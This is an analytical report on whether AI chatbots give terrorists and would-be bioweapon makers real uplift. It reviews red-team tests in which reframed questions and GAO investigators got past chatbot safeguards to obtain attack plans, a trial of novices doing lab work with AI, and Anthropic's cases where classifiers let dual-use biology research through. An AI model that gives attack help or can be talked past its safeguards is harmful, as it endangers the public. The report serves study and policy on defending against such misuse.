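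HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. She also did not test whether the same evasions would work against the latest safeguards. The interviewees met refusals and needed training and outside help to deal with them. ICCT goes further than this evidence when it concludes from her research that terrorist groups can easily get past all of the chatbots' guardrails. Some interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but they described only conventional uses of AI.

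The companies' own records could help check the testimony. A company that could identify the groups' accounts could see what the groups asked and what answers they received. The records would still not show what the fighters did with the answers.

### Three tests of what chatbots will answer

Researchers can also pose as would-be attackers and count how often chatbots help. Three organisations have published large tests of this kind, each measuring something different.

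Tech Against Terrorism, a group that the UN's counter-terrorism directorate supports, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real cases and published the results in July 2026. DW reports that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information, rising to 42% when the researchers framed the same questions differently. The 32% is a share of requests, so some accounts, including ICCT's, are mistaken in saying that a third of the models helped. Refusals varied widely by subject, from about 80% of requests on one topic to about a third on others.

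CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed Tech Against Terrorism's safety test in October. This figure counts models, so it depends on the pass mark. Suppose that ten models each give usable answers to a third of the requests. All ten fail if the most a model may help with is a quarter of requests, but all ten pass if the limit is half. The change from 32% in July to three in five in October therefore does not mean that chatbots became twice as dangerous.

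The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots with CNN. AI CERTS's *Chatbots and Dual-Use Threat Mitigation After Killer Apps Report* says the testers posed as 13-year-olds in Ireland and the United States in November and December 2025 and ran nine violent scenarios with two prompts each. They included noticeable hints of violent intent. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to Security Management, Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of its responses, while Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Claude also tried to talk the user out of violence in 76% of its responses.

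The differences between chatbots matter more than the average. The testers gave all ten chatbots the same scenarios in the same two months, and some refused far more often than others. The companies behind the most compliant chatbots could therefore have made them refuse more with methods that already existed. The test included only dangerous requests, so it did not measure how often the stricter chatbots also refused harmless ones, for example from a novelist or a pupil writing about a historical assassination.

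The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok between December 2025 and October 2026. News Radio 94.3 WSC's *AI Chatbots Generate Terror Plans, GAO Report Finds* (2026) reports that GAO investigators got past the chatbots' safeguards and obtained attack plans within 12 hours. The GAO published its findings on 18 November and made no specific recommendations. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the investigation, plans to hold hearings in January.

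All four companies acknowledged the findings and promised to improve their safeguards. Google and OpenAI added that the GAO had used earlier models. That is a fair point about their current products, since any ten-month test will include models that have since been replaced. It does not answer the criticism of their past conduct, because the public was using those models too. Anthropic correctly observed that determined users can bypass AI safeguards, but terrorists are likely to be determined users, which is the reason for the test.

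The GAO and the Center for Countering Digital Hate found different weaknesses, and a company could do well on one test and badly on the other. The GAO's investigators worked to defeat the safeguards, as Boko Haram's trained users said they did, so their test is the better guide to what an organised group could obtain. The Center's testers posed as teenagers and often got help just by asking, which better reflects what an impulsive lone attacker would encounter.

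### Why a helpful answer is not yet uplift

All of these tests measure which questions a chatbot will answer. Uplift also depends on what the person could have done without it. Suppose a chatbot gives usable answers to 32 of 100 dangerous questions, and a person with a search engine finds usable answers to 30 of them in the same time. The chatbot then adds two answers. If the person finds only five with the search engine, the chatbot adds 27, but the published figure would still be 32%.

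An answer helps an attacker only if it is correct and he can act on it, even when a search engine could not have supplied it. The testers judged the answers by reading them, and nobody tried to carry them out. Juelich describes the plans that the GAO obtained as viable, but carrying out a plan that looks viable still requires materials, skill and luck. The laboratory trial in the next section measures part of the difference between having a plan and carrying it out.

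Sceptics think the overall effect is modest. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, accepts that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient and accessible, but finds limited evidence that it significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also expects no sudden transformation, but thinks AI will lower the barriers to planning. Dass told DW that a would-be attacker can already find dangerous instructions online fairly easily, and that an attack's success depends on much more than information.

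Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he says AI makes it faster and easier to find, which matters most for people who would otherwise have given up. He also distinguishes between finding a manual and having a coach. A reader cannot ask a manual about their own mistake, and a beginner who does not understand one step may never get to the next.

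Hadley's argument is plausible for beginners, but neither Las Vegas nor Pirkkala supports it. The Las Vegas attacker already had military training, and the Pirkkala attacker used a weapon that required none. The best evidence would be a complicated attack by someone who plainly lacked the skill to prepare it alone, with chat logs showing where the help was decisive. The Boko Haram interviews come closer because they describe repeated practical advice, but Boko Haram is an experienced armed group with other sources of instruction.

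Comparisons of skill, such as experiments that measure how well people complete a task, also leave out the chatbot's possible effect on the decision to attack. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there is not necessarily evidence of AI causing more people to become terrorists, but she thinks it can speed up a person's progress towards violence by endorsing grievances the person already has. A chatbot could therefore make someone more willing to attack without giving them any new ability.

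### When a company should alert the police

In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had earlier banned her from ChatGPT for breaking its rules, but had not told the police. She opened a second account and kept using the chatbot before the attack.

The family of a critically wounded child sued OpenAI. According to Security Management, the lawsuit claims that ChatGPT gave the attacker "information, guidance, and assistance" and acted as her confidant and ally, and that the company knew of her long-range plans for a mass-casualty attack and did nothing about them. OpenAI had not publicly responded to the allegations when Security Management reported the case. DW reports that British Columbia also intends to sue the company for failing to report the attacker's violent ChatGPT activity.

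OpenAI said that what it had seen did not meet its threshold for informing the police, which is "credible and imminent planning". A plan is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if the attack is close. A plan made months ahead may therefore be credible but not imminent. If the lawsuit's description of long-range planning is accurate, the imminence requirement kept the company from alerting the police in the kind of case where they would have had the most time to act.

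The main objection to a lower reporting threshold concerns privacy. People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. Some write violent fiction, some have unwanted violent thoughts they will never act on, and some are briefly angry. If they expect a company to report such conversations, they may stop seeking help, and a mistaken report can bring armed officers to the home of a frightened or mentally ill person. Once companies have built a system for reporting violence, governments could also require them to report dissent.

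This objection is stronger because real attackers are rare. A hypothetical chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are preparing an attack. An automated system identifies 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 of the other users. It will flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags will be preparing an attack. If the company reported everyone flagged, the police would spend almost all their time on harmless people and might miss the 90 attackers.

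Supporters of reporting can reply that companies need not forward every alarm. If trained staff read the flagged conversations, dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 80 of the 90 real ones, they would send the police 180 names, 80 of them correctly flagged. These reviewers are unrealistically accurate, but even much worse ones would greatly reduce the number of innocent people reported. However, company employees would have to read thousands of private conversations.

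In Tumbler Ridge, the company had already looked at the account closely enough to ban it, so much of the intrusion on the user's privacy had already happened. The company still had to decide whether to act on what it knew. Therapists have faced a similar decision for decades. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. However, a therapist has met the patient and can ask further questions, while a company may have only a few messages from a stranger.

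A workable rule could stop requiring that an attack be imminent but keep a high standard for whether the threat is credible. Staff could report a user who has named a target, taken steps towards an attack and shown a persistent interest in carrying it out, even if no date is near. A single violent remark would not be enough. If a user banned for violent content opens another account and returns to the same subject, that should count as further evidence. But the company has to recognise the returning user, which OpenAI did not do in time. It has since told the Canadian government that it will improve its detection of people who evade its safeguards and give priority to the highest-risk offenders.

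People can easily overestimate how clear the warning was, because they now know what the attacker did. A fair assessment of OpenAI's decision would compare her conversations with those of users it banned for similar reasons who never hurt anyone. The company had a hard choice if many of those conversations looked just as alarming, but if hers stood out, its threshold was too high or its staff applied it badly.

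None of this helps when a plotter runs an open-weight model at home. A stricter reporting rule could also push careful plotters towards such models, or towards companies that do not report. It would still catch careless ones, such as an attacker who goes back to the service that banned her.

### Predictions about the first major attack

In the Belfer Center paper of October 2026, Casper, Kamachee, Juelich and their colleagues consider a much larger attack. They imagine that the first major terrorist attack in which AI plays an important part has already happened, and examine how mistakes by developers, distributors of models and governments might have contributed to it, an exercise known as a pre-mortem. They finish with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might occur.

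A prediction is falsifiable if some possible event would prove it wrong. "Terrorists will misuse AI" is barely falsifiable, because almost any incident would confirm it. A forecast that attackers will use a particular kind of model, or that a particular safeguard will fail, is more useful because developers and governments can act on it in advance and anyone can later check whether it was right.

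Predictions about how an attack will happen, unlike predictions about when, cannot be proved wrong until an attack happens. A decade without one might even mean that governments had taken the warning seriously. The nine predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical terrorism, so the Las Vegas explosion, the Pirkkala stabbing and Boko Haram's conventional attacks do not test them.

To check the predictions after a major attack, investigators would also have to agree that AI had enabled it. They would need to know what the attacker could already do, which answers he used, and whether he could have found the same help elsewhere. A chat log on the attacker's computer would not be enough, as the Las Vegas case shows. The judgement would be much easier if companies kept usable records and shared them with investigators under proper legal safeguards.

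## A laboratory trial of whether AI helps beginners

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, teaching themselves molecular biology. About half of them could use the best AI models of the time, and the others had only the ordinary internet. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures how capable AI is in synthetic biology, ran the trial. AI models had begun to beat experts on written biology tests, but nobody knew whether they would help a beginner do lab work.

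### How the trial worked

The participants came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Four in five were undergraduates and half studied a biological science, so many knew some of the theory.

Everyone first took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Random assignment spreads differences between people, such as motivation, roughly evenly across the groups. If participants had chosen for themselves, the most motivated might have picked AI, and the researchers could not have separated the effect of AI from the effect of motivation.

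The AI group could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but filters blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could ask another person for advice.

The trial had five tasks and 39 sessions of four hours each. Staff told the participants what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a method, learn the equipment and pick the right supplies from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. A warm-up task tested whether they could measure small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth task was measuring genetic material. The core tasks are a safe stand-in for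 the laboratory work of making a virus. The tasks used low-risk materials that were unrelated to one another.

The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, whether a participant completed all three core tasks, was registered in advance, which stops researchers from making many comparisons and presenting the most striking one as the main result. These precautions are reassuring because the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped to pay for the trial and had a representative on its advisory board.

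### The results

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks. The AI group nevertheless did better on four of the five individual tasks, as these success rates from Active Site and Hong and colleagues show:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
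| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The clearest difference was in growing cells, though it fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059, where the usual limit is 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the other group, and this difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. However, the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

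Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. Because the steps within a task follow one another, a person who gives up early misses every later step, so the 22 comparisons provide little more evidence than four independent ones would. Still, they suggest that AI helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even when they did not finish.

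Most forecasters had expected much higher completion rates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the predictions of 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate forecasts. Their median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, although the sample included only 17 virologists. After learning the results, the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large man-made outbreak.

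### What nine successes can show

If AI made no difference, the same nine people would have completed the core tasks whichever group they were in. Random assignment would then be almost like tossing a coin for each of them, and four or more would land in the AI group about 76% of the time. This probability is the trial's main statistical result, P = 0.759.

The result would also be unsurprising if AI helped. Had two more people in the AI group succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, against 6.6% for the other group. The paper puts the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. To show that AI has no important effect, a trial would need a narrow interval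 close to 1.

Chance affected the result even more than the number of participants suggests. If success at one core task had been unrelated to success at the others, the rates in the table imply that only about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three, but the actual figures were several times higher. One reason is that participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus task. Another is probably that the same few able people did well at everything, so the result depended heavily on which group they happened to be in.

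The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. At the lower success rate they actually saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance if AI tripled the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%. By the standard formula, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

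The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. This estimate deserves less weight than a measure registered in advance, because the researchers chose the model after the trial, but it uses far more information than the nine successes alone.

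With 4 successes among 77 people, the true success rate for such a group probably lies between 2% and 13%, far below the 27% the forecasters predicted. They also predicted that AI would roughly double the success rate, which may still be right because it is within the confidence interval. The trial suggests that AI models of mid-2025 gave beginners a modest benefit in the laboratory, or perhaps none, and did not make most of them competent.

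### Larger gains at a computer

In February 2026, the same month the trial's results appeared, researchers from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio published a study with a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems that people can solve entirely on a computer ("in silico"). The participants had plenty of time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those in the AI condition could consult several models and compare the answers.

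The headline claim that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet is based on an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of successes to failures. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high, with a reported rise from about 5% to over 17%. This fits the odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying by 4.16 gives about 21 to 95, which is an accuracy of 18%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, and even its lower end is a large effect.

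Beginners with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On a test of virology troubleshooting, they scored 27.7%, against 22.2% for the experts and 5.1% for beginners without AI. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result does not mean that the beginners had become experts. On the fourth set, a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher.

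The study was small. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between the two conditions, and 47 people with a scientific background and programming experience did the coding tasks. Alternating makes good use of a small group because it compares people with themselves, but ten people cannot represent beginners in general.

AI gave no advantage on one problem set, where participants scored 53% with it and 58% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because everyone had received the key scientific paper for that set. If so, much of the AI's value elsewhere lay in finding the right information. Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

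One study tested answers and the other tested laboratory work, so they do not contradict each other. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn against comparing such estimates directly. They recommend measuring separately how much AI helps people find information, plan, troubleshoot, carry out the work and recover from failure.

### Why good answers do not become good experiments

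Beginners lose some of the help AI could give them before they start any laboratory work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) reports a medical trial in which AI models working alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of test cases. Members of the public using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. The task required no practical skill, so the loss must have come from the conversation between the person and the model.

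The Scale AI and SecureBio study had a similar result. On the molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49.2%, while beginners using it scored 25.3%. Experts write the questions in such tests, using the right technical terms and including all the relevant facts. A beginner may leave out an important fact, misunderstand the reply or reject a correct answer in favour of a wrong one. In a laboratory, the beginner also has to notice that something has gone wrong before asking about it.

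Some of AI's help also fails to carry over to lab work because people there rely on tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing or watching and find hard to put into words. For example, an experienced scientist can often see at a glance whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows movements that a written answer can only describe. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users came to think less of the help they were getting, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

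In early trials for the Los Alamos pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, which told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers then switched to a text model, OpenAI's o1, which seemed to solve the problem, although users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

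In the main part of the pilot, ten laboratory employees with no experience of such work attempted the three-day task of making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the two groups harder to compare. After second attempts, four of the five with AI had succeeded. For the group without AI, the paper reports one first-time success and one later success but gives the total as three. The researchers treat the pilot as a lesson in how to design such studies, not as a measurement of uplift.

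Small errors also matter more in laboratory work than on a test, because one bad step can ruin a whole experiment, while a wrong answer loses only the credit for that question. If a beginner has an 80% chance of getting each step of a ten-step experiment right, the chance of getting them all right is about 11%. Better advice that raised the chance per step to 85% would raise the total to about 20%. Participants in the trial could try again, which reduces this effect, but each new attempt took days.

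### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks makes it less certain that hands-on skill is the main obstacle, which many people took the trial to prove. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reanalyses the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right components and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

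The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct components, and 12 of them completed the task. But many had also requested wrong components and then used those. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used the right components and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

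The AI models had often given bad advice on these choices. In the most optimistic case, all 60 people who requested any components would have chosen correctly and succeeded at the same 41% rate, so about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at practical work. Of those 29 people, 17 still failed for lack of hands-on skill.

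Jia, Bostock and Mak, also scientists at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lab inexperience as a protection, because some misuse would require only basic skills. The trial partly supports them, since 55% of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the trial's researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. But more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks in 156 hours, even with a fully equipped laboratory, which gives some support to their opponents. The need for hands-on skill is a real barrier, but people can learn the skill, and some tasks require much more of it than others.

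### Whether newer models would help more

The models used in the trial are now more than a year old, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that the trial's result still holds. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. Anthropic has since concluded that one of its newer models, Claude Fable 5, could give significant uplift.

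Forecasters expect slower progress in the laboratory. After seeing the results, the people surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too cautious, because the same people had just learned that their earlier ones were too high. They also made the new forecasts before the reanalysis showed how much of the failure was due to bad advice.

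Tests from late 2026 suggest that the newest models still have trouble with laboratory judgement. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real research projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but sensible choice. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, also found models weaker on tasks that called for expert intuition.

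OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. It notes that older tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may be less ambiguous than ordinary laboratory results. High scores on those tests could therefore overstate how much a model would help someone with a blurred image and a failed experiment.

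Professional scientists have noticed the same gap. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Automation could change this. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which programs written by an OpenAI model directed a robot that assembled DNA correctly. Using such a robot takes less manual skill than doing the work by hand, but few beginners have access to one.

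Determining how much newer models help will require another trial. One of the first trial's senior authors, writing for METR in February 2026, proposed running such trials about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark. The author considers a shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than money. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues were still discussing trials with more advanced models as something for the future.

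### Whether the participants used AI well

Some participants hardly used the AI, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. Forty percent never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of the equipment or the cells might have helped them find a mistake. People with more practice using AI might have got much more help from the same models.

However, people in the AI group who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This is weak evidence, because the estimate pointed towards a benefit from heavier use but had a wide margin of error, and participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. There is also no reason to assume that a real attacker would be good at using AI, though someone with months to practise might be, and the public is becoming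 more skilled every year.

The trial's conditions made success easier than it would be for an attacker in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or hide what they were doing, and they practised separate tasks instead of completing one continuous project. But they had only 156 hours, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues therefore do not offer the result as an estimate of the worst that an attacker with AI could do. The comparison between the groups is more informative than the success rates themselves, because both groups worked under the same conditions.

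### Testing beginners or experts

Beginners deserve attention because there are so many of them. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, a country with 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists would have about 100 dangerous beginners and most likely no dangerous biologists. A biologist would have to be a thousand times as likely to succeed as a beginner for the two groups to pose the same risk.

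That ratio is not absurd if almost every beginner fails. Trained people have also been involved in past biological attacks. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with scientific degrees, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters of 2001. If AI helps experts first, trials with beginners could look reassuring for years after the danger has begun to grow.

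Chan and colleagues think people with basic university training may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. The trial found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from AI, but no participant had much experience, and the researchers could check this only for growing cells.

Evidence on experts comes mostly from written tests. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In safety tests for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, those with AI averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The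 difference was significant, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The test involved 33 people and assessed only written plans.

A laboratory trial would be harder to run with experts, who are expensive to recruit and hard to divide into comparable groups. A crossover design would reduce the grouping problem. Each expert would complete one harmless task with AI and another of similar difficulty without it, and the researchers would compare each person's two results. Half of the experts would start with AI and half without, so that practice on the first task did not favour either condition. Since most experts would eventually finish, the researchers could measure how long they take instead of whether they succeed. This would directly test whether AI turns months of expert work into days.

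## Five investigations of biology research done with Claude

In its September 2026 report, which also covered the ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic described five cases in which practising scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Most of them had links to state institutions or state-funded programmes. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm, and none of the cases involves terrorism.

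Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of this kind. Some news reports made the cases sound more definite than they are. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that researchers used the models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic never claims. Several headlines, including ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI that could have supported biological weapons* (2026), say that the company "blocked" the attempts. Anthropic did ban the accounts it found, but in three of the five cases its safety classifier had let most or all of the work through.

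### What the scientists asked Claude to do

In May 2026 the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The research could have contributed to vaccines and treatments, but it could also have made the virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to work at an institute run by the military. According to Volz's New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, did not know whether anyone intended to turn the research into a weapon, but he found it concerning that a military institution was doing such work.

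The classifier had stopped every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further and found an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped to edit documents about the same chikungunya research, and Anthropic infers from them that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

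A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, seeking help with planning studies, analysing data, prioritising experiments and writing up the work. The research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create one, and a laboratory accident could cause serious harm. The researcher was affiliated with a credible institution, and the plans were at a very early stage.

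All of the bird flu conversations took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic says the classifiers on its stronger models kept the researcher on these weaker ones, but it describes no failed attempts to use a stronger model, so cost or habit might partly explain the researcher's choice. Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and mainly "clerical", a word that fits Claude's help with editing better than its help with study design.

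Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, drafted a full grant application in about an hour for a laboratory that studies the family of viruses that includes smallpox and mpox. The draft included the main hypothesis, the experimental design, the statistics and a contingency plan. The classifiers did not block it, because its stated aim was benign, but the findings could also help someone make a virus more harmful. The laboratory was associated with a state and had high-containment facilities. The account belonged to an intermediary with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so Anthropic could not treat all the account's activity as one person's.

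This is the clearest case of Claude saving an expert time. A scientist can spend weeks on a grant application, and lack of funding is one of the barriers to an ambitious project. But an application is only a plan, and the laboratory already had trained staff and equipment that a beginner would lack.

The remaining two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which do not spread from person to person. One researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of substances from venomous animals, and then software for designing related molecules. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the substances resembled export-controlled toxins. The work was part of a state-supported programme in a country that international assessments had already raised concerns about.

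Another researcher used Claude to redesign toxins on a computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. This researcher also wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to describe some of the materials vaguely. The vagueness might be a sign of a secret weapons project, but scientists also write vaguely to protect a patent or keep an idea from competitors.

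Anthropic banned both researchers for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude. A scientist in a supported country could have done the same work without breaking those rules.

### Why the classifier let much of the work through

Anthropic writes that its classifier allowed the venom and toxin research "by design". The classifier was meant to keep beginners from getting help with known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop specialists from studying new molecules. ABC News quotes the company as explaining that its 2025 models were too weak to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so protection against novices seemed sufficient. Anthropic can no longer say that its newer models are too weak to give such help, and it gave Claude Fable 5 a much broader filter. None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model.

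A filter aimed at beginners and known weapons can be fairly narrow, since few people have a harmless reason to ask for step-by-step help with such a weapon. But designing new molecules is everyday work in drug discovery. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August Claude designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing a drug. Anthropic warned at the time that the same abilities could help people do dangerous research, and it withheld protein design from general users of its most capable model.

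Anthropic concludes that in such specialised fields a classifier cannot stop harmful work without also blocking beneficial work. For example, two laboratories might send the same question about a molecule from a venom, one to develop a painkiller and the other to develop a weapon. A classifier given only the question has to treat them alike, so it either helps both or blocks both. Making the classifier more accurate does not solve this, because nothing in the question distinguishes the two laboratories.

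However, real users reveal more about themselves over a whole account than in a single question. Anthropic learned about the military institute from the grant application and about the state programmes from what the researchers had told Claude. Software that reviewed whole accounts could pick up some of these clues without a formal identity check. It would work best on people who do not expect their accounts to be reviewed, and there may be fewer of them now that Anthropic has published its findings.

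### Whether identity would settle the question

Anthropic wants companies to consider who is asking as well as what they ask. It proposes keeping filters for the most dangerous content, offering advanced biological capabilities only through trusted access, and retaining enough data to notice misuse. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* also recommends trusted access for powerful biological models, with checks like those banks make on new customers.

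Other programmes already use a person's institution as a signal. OpenAI offers its life-sciences model to eligible academic laboratories (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*) and extends access to vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). Applicants for Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists must verify that they lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution (*Expanding support for scientists*).

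But a researcher's institution is weak evidence of intent. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 virologists work on weapons, and half of those 10 are at military institutes, compared with a tenth of the others. A company that investigated every virologist at a military institute would examine 1,004 people and find five who work on weapons. Virologists at military institutes would be about five times as likely to work on weapons as virologists overall, yet about 199 out of every 200 people investigated would be innocent.

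The real proportion is unknown, and the history of terrorism is a poor guide to it. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. States have employed far more people on biological weapons than terrorists have. The Soviet programme Biopreparat had thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. As Anthropic points out, a scientist may therefore not know the purpose of the work. An interview or signed declaration would not reveal a purpose the applicant was never told.

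Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, considers it impossible to tell from Anthropic's report whether the research in the five cases had any connection to a state weapons programme. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying that the pathogens occur naturally in various parts of the world and are current threats to public health, so "studying them is not suspicious on its own". A military affiliation does not prove an offensive purpose either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that could harm its troops.

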